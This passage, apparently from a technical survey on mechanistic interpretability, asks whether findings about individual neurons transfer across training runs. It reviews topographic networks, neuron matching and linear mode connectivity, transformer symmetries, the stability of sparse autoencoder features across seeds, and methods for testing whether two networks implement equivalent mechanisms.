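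Nainani did not compare seeds. The margins of error come from running 50 random samples of 500 images through the same five networks, so they reflect variation between images, not between training runs. We can't tell whether a second BIMT network would have its circle circuit in the same place, or even whether the five methods would rank in the same order with different seeds.

### Maps in language models

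Neuroscientists have built spatial networks for a different purpose, which is to explain why neighbouring neurons in the brain often respond to similar things. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, did this for a language model about the size of GPT-2 Small. They placed the 784 outputs of each layer on a grid of 28 by 28 and added a spatial loss to the usual training loss:

SL = ½(1 − corr(r, d)).

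Here r lists how strongly the activations of each pair of units correlate, d lists 1 divided by the distance between them, and corr is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. The loss is low when nearby units respond alike and distant units do not.

For example, three units a, b and c occupy three positions in a row, one step apart. The correlation is 0.8 between a and b, 0.8 between b and c, and 0.2 between a and c. In the order a, b, c, the similar pairs are neighbours and the loss is 0. In the order a, c, b, the loss is 0.75. The order c, b, a also has a loss of 0, because a mirror image keeps all the distances. A layout on a square grid has eight equivalent versions, counting rotations and reflections.

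After training, TopoLM had clusters of units that responded more strongly to verbs or to nouns. On a measure of clustering where 0 is a random arrangement and 1 is the maximum, TopoLM scored 0.48 and a control model without the spatial loss scored 0.11. TopoLM did worse than the control on a grammar test (0.71 against 0.76) and slightly better on a set of language-understanding tasks (0.68 against 0.65).

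The grid covers only what each layer adds to the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The hidden neurons inside each feed-forward layer have no positions, so they keep their full permutation symmetry. Rathi and colleagues shuffled the positions separately in each layer, because otherwise the model copied one map through the whole network. Anyone comparing two runs by location would have to use the same shuffles in both.

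*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) builds the spatial constraint into the model's attention mechanism instead of the loss. In attention, each word fragment has a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and the match between one fragment's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. Normally, entry 17 of the query is multiplied only by entry 17 of the key. In Topoformer, the entries lie on a grid, and each key entry is multiplied by the sum of the query entries near it, which pushes neighbouring query entries towards similar roles. Topoformer also allows only short connections in the layer that processes attention's output.

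The large version of Binhuraib and colleagues' model averaged 75.3 on a standard set of language tasks, against 76.9 for a comparable model without the constraints. Its units formed smooth maps for contrasts such as sentences about living and non-living things. But they warn that the dimensions organising the maps "were not easily interpreted". The overall activation patterns for different kinds of sentences also overlapped heavily, as they do in ordinary models. So even within one run, a unit's position gives only a limited idea of what the unit does.

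Neither study shows whether the maps recur across seeds. Rathi and colleagues trained one topographic model and one control, and Binhuraib and colleagues compared Topoformer with models that lack its constraints.

### The same place, or only the same kind of map?

Vision models provide better evidence, because several groups trained them from more than one random start. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of a network in which each unit has its own weights and receives input from a limited area of the layer below. A smoothness penalty makes the weights of neighbouring units more similar. In the first layer, units in the centre came to detect a wide variety of edge orientations, while units near the border detected a more uniform set. The researchers had found the same pattern in all ten networks in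 an earlier version of the study (2023), published under nearly the same title.

This region of varied detectors was always in the same place because photographs tend to have their subject near the middle, which makes varied detectors most useful there. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training images 30 pixels towards the bottom right, the region shifted as well. Since the input determines where the region is, a finding about the region can transfer between training runs by location, though only at the scale of a region.

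The region also matters for the network's accuracy. At a middle setting of the smoothness penalty, switching off a quarter of the units where detectors were most varied cut accuracy from 36% to 10% on average, while switching off a quarter in the most uniform areas cut it to 29%. But Lu and colleagues chose the units from each network's own map, so they didn't test whether a map from one network could predict the damage in another.

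The last layer has no such anchor in the image, because each unit there receives input from the whole picture. Clusters of units that prefer faces, tools or places still formed in every network. Lu and colleagues compared the size of these clusters across seeds but not their coordinates, so we have evidence that the same kind of map recurs but not that it recurs in the same place.

Their results are more encouraging for checkpoints. The maps appeared in the first few passes through the data and then stayed broadly stable while accuracy kept improving. A rough description of what a region does could therefore hold for most of a run, even as training changes individual units.

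Keller, Gao and Welling (2021), in *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, come closest to comparing locations across seeds. They trained a network with units on a 64-by-64 grid from four random starts. In every run, the clusters for faces, bodies and places had similar sizes and relative positions. The grid's left edge joins its right and its top joins its bottom, so the whole map can shift to any of 4,096 positions without changing the distances between units. Nothing in the layout therefore ties a cluster to the same coordinates in every run, although its neighbours may be the same. The comparison was also easy, because all four runs used the same pretrained image network and trained only a small model on top of it.

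Other studies show that a statistical pattern holds across seeds but do not test where it appears. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, for example, averages the responses of the most selective units over five random starts of a topographic vision model. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, also test what the units do. They trained image classifiers from three seeds with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring units' weights. For each of 20 classes of image, they found the 16 units that responded most, then copied those units' activations from an image of that class into the network's processing of another image. At the strongest penalty, this changed the network's output 2.79 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random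 units, compared with 1.68 times as much without the penalty.

The ratio was between 2.5 and 3 for every seed, so the general claim replicates. But Ranka and colleagues selected the 16 units separately in each network and didn't check whether they were in the same places. The units were also barely clustered, averaging 9.9 grid steps apart compared with 10.6 for random units. Individual units were no more selective for particular classes than in ordinary training, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

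Smoothness penalties may even make it harder to fix the identity of single neurons. They make neighbouring neurons more alike, so even if the maps were the same across runs, the next layer could rely on different neighbours in different runs, as it did with the two identical neurons in the toy example.

Real brains don't have a fixed numbering either, so neuroscientists have to match one brain to another despite the physical pressure to keep wiring short. *Hyperalignment* describes methods for comparing brain scans across people, whose category-selective regions differ in their exact locations and borders. Researchers first use people's brain responses to a film to work out how the activity patterns in one brain correspond to those in another. They can then predict one person's map of face-selective areas from other people's scans, with local correlations above 0.8 in several regions.

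## The case for matching neurons after training

Researchers who study neural networks may not need to change training to make neurons correspond across runs. They could match neurons afterwards, as neuroscientists must do with brains that have already developed. This should be much easier than in brains, because researchers can record every neuron on any input and read every weight. Matching doesn't reduce accuracy, because training stays the same. It also works on existing networks, whereas frozen weights and wiring penalties only help with networks that haven't been trained yet. If matching were reliable, the arbitrary numbering of neurons would be a small inconvenience, and findings could transfer after matching.

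Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early attempt to match neurons across networks in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to see whether the copies would learn the same features. All four had almost the same accuracy, between 58.6% and 58.9%. For the best-matched neurons, the image patches that activated them most looked nearly identical in two networks. Other neurons, including most of those in the middle layers, had no close counterpart.

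### Matching by activations

Their method, now usually called activation matching, has four steps.

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record every neuron's activations.
2. Take each neuron in the first network with each neuron in the same layer of the second, and calculate the correlation between their activations. Correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't matter if one neuron's activations are always twice as large as the other's.
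3. Pair each neuron in the first network with a different neuron in the second, so that the sum of the correlations is as high as possible.
4. Reorder the second network's neurons, along with their weights, so that partners have the same number.

Step 3 is a standard puzzle called the assignment problem. Suppose the first network has neurons a₁, a₂ and a₃, the second has b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the correlations are as follows.

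| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| a₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A greedy method takes the highest correlation first and pairs a₁ with b₁. The best remaining pair is a₃ with b₃, which leaves a₂ with b₂. The total is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. But a₂ correlates well only with b₁, while a₁ correlates almost as well with b₂. Pairing a₁ with b₂, a₂ with b₁ and a₃ with b₃ gives 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.3 = 1.95, the best of the six possible assignments. A layer of 512 neurons has too many assignments to try them all, but efficient algorithms always find the best one.

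Li, Yosinski and colleagues also tried letting neurons share a partner. In the table, a₁ and a₂ would then both pair with b₁. This helps when two networks use different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, a one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

### Every neuron gets a partner

The pair a₃ and b₃ shows a weakness of the method. Their correlation is only 0.3, but the algorithm returns them in the same form as the other two pairs. A one-to-one matching always gives every neuron a partner, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Anyone who applies a finding about a₃ to b₃ without checking the correlation may be comparing unrelated neurons.

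We therefore need to know how high the correlations would be by chance. If we record two unrelated neurons on 100 independent inputs, their correlation will typically be about 0.1 in either direction. But matching picks the best of many candidates. Among 512 unrelated neurons, the highest correlation with a₃ would be about 0.3, so b₃ would match a₃ no better than chance. With 10,000 inputs, the highest chance correlation would be about 0.03, and a correlation of 0.3 would be well above chance.

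Neurons can correlate for uninteresting reasons, such as both responding to bright images, and using more inputs doesn't fix this. A stricter baseline is to match the first network to an untrained network of the same design. If a₃ matches a neuron there equally well, its match in the trained network is weak evidence of what training produced.

### Matching by weights

A neuron's weights determine what it computes, so we can also compare weights and do without data. Ainsworth and colleagues do this in Git Re-Basin with a method called weight matching. It looks for the reordering π of network B that brings its weights as close as possible to network A's:

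minimise ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖².

In the toy networks A and B, each of the four weights differs by 2, so the squared distance is 16. Swapping B's neurons reduces it to 0.

Neurons are harder to match in deeper networks because the layers depend on each other. Each neuron in the second hidden layer has one weight for every neuron in the first, so we can't compare those weights between two networks until we have matched the first layer. But to match the first layer properly, we also need to compare its outgoing weights, and their order depends on the second layer. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best reordering is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

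Ainsworth and colleagues settle for a good reordering instead of the best one. Their weight-matching algorithm starts with every neuron in its original position and visits the layers in random order. At each layer, it holds the rest of the network fixed, scores every pair of neurons by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are, and solves the assignment problem. It repeats this until nothing changes, usually within seconds or a few minutes. They also tried a much slower method that adjusts the reordering to directly lower the loss of the averaged network. This gave the lowest barriers, but the improvement over weight matching was fairly small.

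### The conjecture that order explains the barriers

This work tested a conjecture that Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues made in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021). They proposed that if networks are wide enough, most of those produced by ordinary training would have no loss barrier between them once their neurons were put in the right order. The barriers between networks trained from different seeds would then come almost entirely from the arbitrary numbering of their neurons.

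Entezari and colleagues couldn't search all possible orderings, so they tested the idea indirectly. They made several copies of one trained network, each with its neurons randomly shuffled, and compared the barriers between these copies with the barriers between networks trained from different seeds. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two kinds of barrier were similar in size. We would expect this if networks from different seeds differed only in neuron order, but networks that had learned different things might also have barriers of that size. Their proof covers only untrained networks with one wide hidden layer.

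Weight matching provided more direct evidence. Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier for small networks that classify handwritten digits and for very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they reduced it by 67%. A barrier remained in ResNets of ordinary width and in the other convolutional networks they tried. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, derive a similar effect of width for networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network. After reordering, the barrier falls, rises and then falls again as the layer gets wider. Once the layer is wide enough, the barrier shrinks towards zero at a rate of about 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons, so halving it takes about four times as many neurons.

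A barrier that remains after reordering doesn't refute the conjecture, because a better reordering might exist. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for realistic networks. They constructed pairs of networks that no reordering can connect, but ordinary training doesn't produce such pairs. Reordering must therefore work partly because of training, not just because of the network's design.

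Some of the remaining barrier may also have causes other than bad matches. Jordan and colleagues (2022) found in *REPAIR* that activations vary much less in an averaged network than in the originals. If two matched neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75% of the variance of either neuron, and this reduction can build up over many layers. Jordan and colleagues lowered the barriers by rescaling the activations, without changing which neurons were paired.

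### One matching for a whole training run

Ainsworth and colleagues couldn't connect networks early in training. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the matching method caused this failure. They trained two image classifiers from different random starts for 150 passes through the data. Weight matching failed on checkpoints from before about the 80th pass. But when they matched the finished networks and applied the same reordering to the earlier checkpoints, the averaged network's error fell from about 70 percentage points above the originals' to between 3 and 8 points above at every checkpoint.

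Matching neurons after training could help researchers compare both seeds and checkpoints. A neuron keeps its number within a run, so a single matching at the end could link two runs at every checkpoint. This wouldn't show that any neuron kept the same role throughout training, because two matched neurons could change roles together.

The experiments also showed that weight matching relies on large weights. Removing the smallest weights before matching made no difference, while removing weights at random made the matches worse. Large weights take time to develop, which would explain why the method fails early in training. Activation matching usually worked better, particularly on networks that hadn't finished training.

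### Putting three networks in one order

Most experiments match two networks at a time. Sharma and colleagues point out that these experiments leave open a more useful possibility, strong linear connectivity, in which reordering each network once is enough to connect every pair in the collection. If it holds, interpretability researchers could reorder a hundred networks to fit one reference network and use the same neuron numbers in all of them, instead of calculating 4,950 separate matchings.

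Sharma and colleagues tested this with three networks. They matched two of them to the third, then measured the barrier between those two. The barrier fell as the networks got wider but stayed much higher than when they matched the two directly. A reference network may therefore give a poor shared numbering at ordinary widths. Matching each pair directly avoids this problem but can produce contradictions. For example, neuron A in the first network may match B in the second, and B may match C in the third, while A matches a different neuron in the third. Breaking the symmetry before training avoids these contradictions because every run shares one numbering.

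### Very wide networks without matching

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without reordering their neurons. They averaged independently trained networks that were 16 or 32 times the usual width, and the averaged networks lost little accuracy. This suggests that if width makes matching work better, it isn't simply because wide networks offer more orderings to choose from.

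| Network and data | Accuracy lost without matching (points) | Accuracy lost after weight matching (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, clothing images | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Weight matching did worse than no matching in three of the four cases, although the figures varied a lot between pairs of networks. Randomly shuffling one network's neurons before averaging also did little harm. Ito and colleagues had to rescale the averaged network's outputs to get a low loss as well as high accuracy. This rescaling doesn't change the network's answers.

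A version of the toy network with four hidden neurons shows how this can happen. In one run, neurons 1 and 2 compute relu(x) and relu(−x), while neurons 3 and 4 have only zero weights. In another run, the two pairs swap roles. Averaging the runs halves every weight, so each pair contributes x/4 and the output is x/2. Doubling the output gives x, the correct answer. The averaged network contains scaled-down copies of both originals, which don't interfere with each other because they use different neurons.

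Ito and colleagues similarly found that only a small share of the neurons in a layer of their wide networks were strongly active, and that the active neurons in two networks rarely had the same index numbers. The averaged network therefore behaved like an ensemble that adds the two networks' outputs together. When they trained with much weaker weight decay, the effect disappeared in the convolutional networks and large barriers returned.

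These results are consistent with the conjecture, but they change what we can infer from a low barrier. In the four-neuron example, neuron 1 does half the computation in one run and none in the other.

### Why transformers need more than reordering

The hidden neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers have the usual permutation symmetry, so standard matching methods can handle them. Other parts of a transformer have symmetries beyond permutation.

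Reordering a layer's attention heads doesn't change its output, because the layer adds up the heads' outputs. The weights inside each head can also change without affecting the result. The attention score between two tokens depends on the product of a query and a key, so doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves it the same. More generally, we can apply any invertible linear transformation to the queries if we compensate for it in the keys. The same applies to the value and output weights, which determine what a head copies and where it writes it. Some designs restrict these transformations, for example by encoding token positions in the queries and keys. In the gated feed-forward layers of many recent models, we can also scale up one set of incoming weights and scale down the outgoing weights to match.

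The residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to, can be rotated without changing the function the network computes, as long as every layer reads and writes in the rotated coordinates. For example, if the stream has two entries and holds (5, 0), a neuron with weights (1, 0) reads the first entry and gets 5. If we rotate the stream so that it holds (3, 4), and rotate the neuron's weights in the same way to (0.6, 0.8), the neuron gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, as before. Transformers also normalise the stream before reading it, and a common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. But the rotation spreads what was in one entry over two, and reordering the entries can't undo this.

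RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, and we have to move these factors into the next layer's weights before we can apply a full rotation. If we leave them where they are, we can only reorder entries and flip their signs, according to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026). With LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average of the entries, we can only reorder them.

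Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort these symmetries into four classes, from the strictest to the freest.

| Class | What we can do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the parts | Feed-forward neurons with smooth nonlinearities such as GELU |
| Semi-permutation | Reorder the parts and split one into weighted shares | Relu neurons, attention heads |
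| Orthogonal | Rotate or reflect | The residual stream with RMSNorm |
| Invertible | Apply any reversible linear transformation | Query and key weights, and the other pair of weights in a head |

Network C splits a part of the toy network A into shares, with two neurons that each contribute half of relu(x). The semi-permutation class can therefore express a match that a one-to-one pairing can't.

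Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to cover rotations and attention heads. They also added learned matching, which starts from the weight-matching result and trains the transformations to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. They tested the methods on small Vision Transformers, which classify images, and on two small language models with the GPT-2 architecture. The table shows the loss barriers.

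| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 design, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Rotations eliminated the barrier in the vision models, where matching without them only reduced it. Activation matching did badly, but it used Verma and Elbayad's earlier technique from *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, which reorders parts without rotating them. The table therefore doesn't fairly compare activations and weights as a basis for matching.

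For neuron identity, the most useful result is that learned matching hardly changed the pairings of feed-forward neurons and attention heads that weight matching had found. Almost all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. The original pairings may already have been good, but pairings are also hard to improve by gradual training because a neuron can't be partly switched to a new match.

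In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) kept the pairings fixed for this reason. They transformed both networks instead of fitting one to the other, and brought the barrier close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters, though a small barrier remained for models with billions. A large Vision Transformer stayed above 69% accuracy on ImageNet all along the line. Matching is therefore no longer limited to toy models, although Bürgin and colleagues observe that vision transformers seem easier to align than language models.

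### Do matched neurons do the same job?

All these results are about merged networks, and a merged network can work well even if its matched neurons do different jobs. This happens in very wide networks, and Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) produced the same effect on purpose in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*. They searched for reorderings that keep two networks' computations separate by matching neurons that interfere little with each other. Each network's weights then respond only weakly to the other's activations. With these reorderings, they could connect networks at smaller widths than without any reordering. They could even merge a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on images of clothing by adding their weights together.

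Learned matching is open to a similar doubt. It searches for transformations that lower the barrier, so a low barrier shows that the search succeeded, but not that it did so by pairing neurons with the same role.

The best reply is that weight matching doesn't use the barrier. It pairs neurons with similar weights, so a drop in the barrier afterwards is separate evidence for the match. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai accept that weight matching works differently from their method. They cite earlier analyses showing that it lowers barriers by making the two networks' hidden layers compute similar functions. One of these, *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), describes matched networks whose average has layer outputs close to the average of the two originals' outputs. Ito, Yamada and colleagues found that one of the conditions behind this pattern fails in their unmatched wide networks, so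 researchers can check which kind of low barrier they have. Weight matching also struggled to merge the digit and clothing networks, as we would hope from a method that pairs similar neurons.

Matching neurons after training can even solve a problem that a low barrier doesn't reveal. In the earlier toy example with two identical neurons, the output layer uses neuron 1 in one run and neuron 2 in the other, so switching off neuron 1 has different effects in the two runs even though the barrier is zero. Activation matching can't distinguish the two neurons because their activations are identical. Weight matching also compares outgoing weights, so it pairs neuron 1 in the first run with neuron 2 in the second, and the finding transfers.

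Sharma and colleagues have evidence from real networks that something more specific than low loss can transfer after matching, namely which connections to keep. They repeatedly removed a trained network's smallest weights and retrained it, leaving a sparse set of connections sufficient for full accuracy. They then applied the same set to a second network with a different random start, reset its weights to their values from early in training, and retrained it. With the neurons matched, the second network reached full accuracy with as few as 7% of its connections. Without matching, it fell short at every level of sparsity they tried. The connections that mattered in one run therefore also worked in the other, though the second network could adapt to them during retraining.

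None of this shows what any single pair of neurons does. Thousands of good matches could produce a low barrier even if the pair we care about matches as poorly as a₃ and b₃. To transfer a finding about one neuron, a researcher would need to check that its match is well above chance, then switch off each neuron in its own network and see whether the same behaviour breaks. Researchers could run this experiment on any pair of existing networks without a new training method.

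## The case for comparing features, subspaces or algorithms instead of neurons

Fixing the order of neurons, arranging them in space and matching them after training all assume that the neuron is the right unit to compare. But a network may spread each concept over several neurons, and do so differently in every run, in which case no ordering of the neurons would make two runs agree. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis. A neuron that first looked like a natural unit may turn out to be a detail of one network, while the stable pattern is a subspace or an algorithm.

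### Concepts spread over several neurons

Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Anthropic (2023) used this example to argue that neurons are the wrong unit for understanding a network. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, and each neuron belongs to several combinations. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

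Suppose a layer has four neurons and has to represent six concepts, one at a time. Four neurons form six pairs, so each concept can have its own pair. If "cat" activates neurons 1 and 2, "car" activates 1 and 3, and "moon" activates 1 and 4, then neuron 1 responds to cats, cars and the moon. The next layer can still tell the concepts apart by which two neurons are active.

Six concepts can be assigned to six pairs of neurons in 720 ways. Four neurons have only 24 orderings, so the 720 assignments fall into 30 groups, and reordering the neurons can't turn an assignment in one group into one in another. If training chose an assignment at random, a second run would have a one in five chance of containing a neuron that responds to exactly cats, cars and the moon. Most neurons would therefore have no true counterpart for a matching algorithm to find. Breaking the symmetry would help only if it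 also led every run to the same group. However, all 720 assignments represent the same six concepts.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations to recover such concepts. It takes a list of activations h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

First, the encoder produces a long list z of mostly zeros. Each entry is the strength of one feature, whose direction is the matching column of the table W_dec. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct h. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping z sparse. Some SAEs enforce sparsity with a penalty on z, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest entries. In the four-neuron layer, a good SAE would have a feature with the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), up to scale, that is active for cats.

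A researcher could then report findings about the cat feature instead of neuron 1. But an SAE's features are the hidden neurons of a small network, so their numbering is arbitrary too. Researchers still have to match them between SAEs. A feature also depends on two seeds, one for the network and one for the SAE. We therefore need to check whether two SAEs trained on the same network find the same features before we can learn much from comparing SAEs trained on different networks.

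### Different SAE seeds on one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had about 32,000 features and were trained on the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They matched the features one to one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

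Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted when it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but the feature's similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a network's activations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

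The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs and more after longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well even if most of its features would not reappear in another run.

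### Unstable features in stable subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's layer 7 residual stream, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but they come from a different model and a looser test that ignores the encoder.

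Removing the stable features also did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing the unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features, to compensate for the fact that these are active less than half as often. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments. As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, although automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well. The stable features therefore seem to reflect something GPT-2 learned.

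Unstable features from different seeds can still span the same subspace. Suppose several concepts lie in one plane in activation space. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to cover the plane. One SAE might use directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might use 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs are 60° apart and have a similarity of 0.5, so none of the features count as shared, even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

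Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that this can happen by training SAEs on artificial data with 100 known features. Eighty of them had directions spread over the full 32 dimensions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the main directions of one SAE's unstable features captured a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. A finding about the subspace these directions span could transfer between SAEs even if findings about individual features do not. But it would be rather vague, because the subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some features may be unstable for other reasons.

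### From one network to two

All these SAE results come from training several SAEs on the same network, so we can't infer from them whether a second GPT-2, trained from another seed, would have the same features. Comparing decoder directions wouldn't settle this, because each network's residual stream can be rotated differently, so the same feature could point in unrelated directions. Researchers would have to compare which inputs activate the features, or first learn a translation between the two networks. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Lan and colleagues that found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models. This result, too, is about whole spaces rather than individual features.

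Two methods from 2026 avoid this problem by comparing mechanisms without first listing their parts.

### Interpretive equivalence

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to specify it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The toy networks A, B and C all implement the interpretation "separate positive from negative inputs, then subtract", although C has an extra neuron. Network D, which computes relu(x + 1) − 1, does not implement it.

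It is impossible to check every implementation, so Sun and Toneva use a sample.

1. Find the circuit for the task in each network.
2. Make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit. These parts don't matter for the task, so the variants should keep the same interpretation.
3. Take a variant of the first network. Check whether its activations are closer to those of another variant of the first network or to those of a variant of the second.
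4. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both comparisons n times.

If s is the number of comparisons in which the variant from the same network was at least as close, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round has two comparisons, so s/n lies between 0 and 2. If the variants of the two networks are indistinguishable, the variant from the same network should be closer about half the time, so s/n is 1 and the congruity is 1. If it is always closer, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If it is closer 70% of the time, the congruity is 0.6.

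Two sets of activations count as close if a linear transformation can turn each into the other, so reordering or duplicating neurons doesn't affect the comparison. Copying one of network A's two activations gives the three activations of network C, and dropping the copy gives A's again. For inputs between −1 and 1, D's only neuron computes x + 1, which is a straight line. No linear transformation can turn a straight line into relu(x), which has a bend at zero, so the measure separates D from the others.

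Sun and Toneva first tested the method on algorithms they already knew. They designed six ways to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its entries. They built each algorithm into a transformer by hand and generated 100 variants of it. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

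The next comparison was between GPT-2 and Pythia models completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The method classified Pythia-160M as equivalent to Pythia-2.8B, so researchers could study the small model and apply their description to the large one.

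This is good evidence that descriptions transfer across model sizes, but the experiment did not compare seeds. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, which may account for some of the low congruity between them. Researchers using the method still have to find a circuit in each network. Even when two networks are equivalent, the score doesn't show which part of the second does the job of a given part of the first.

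The formula can also hide an asymmetry between the two networks. Suppose the variants of one network are very similar, while those of the other vary widely around them. Variants of the first network might then always be closest to each other, while variants of the second are always closer to the first network than to each other. That gives s/n = 1 and a perfect congruity of 1, even though the two groups are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the asymmetry.

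Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the result also depends on the similarity measure, since two networks can be alike by one measure and different by another. For example, if one network stretches the distances between inputs without changing their order, every input keeps the same nearest neighbours, but a similarity score based on the distances themselves may fall. Sun and Toneva's method can therefore show only that two networks are equivalent up to linear transformations.

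### Tensor similarity

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares networks directly from their weights. It uses networks in which each hidden neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, instead of applying a nonlinearity such as ReLU to one sum. The output is then a polynomial, and two polynomials are the same function exactly when their coefficients are equal.

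Suppose network P has one hidden neuron that computes (x + y)(x − y). Network Q has two, which compute x² and y², and its output layer subtracts the second from the first. Both networks compute x² − y², but their neurons can't be matched one to one.

The method has three steps.

1. Combine each network's weights into a table of coefficients, called a tensor.
2. Average the entries that differ only in the order of the inputs, because x·y and y·x are the same.
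3. Calculate the similarity of the two tables.

For networks f and g with one output, the similarity is

sim(f, g) = E[f·g] / √(E[f²] · E[g²]),

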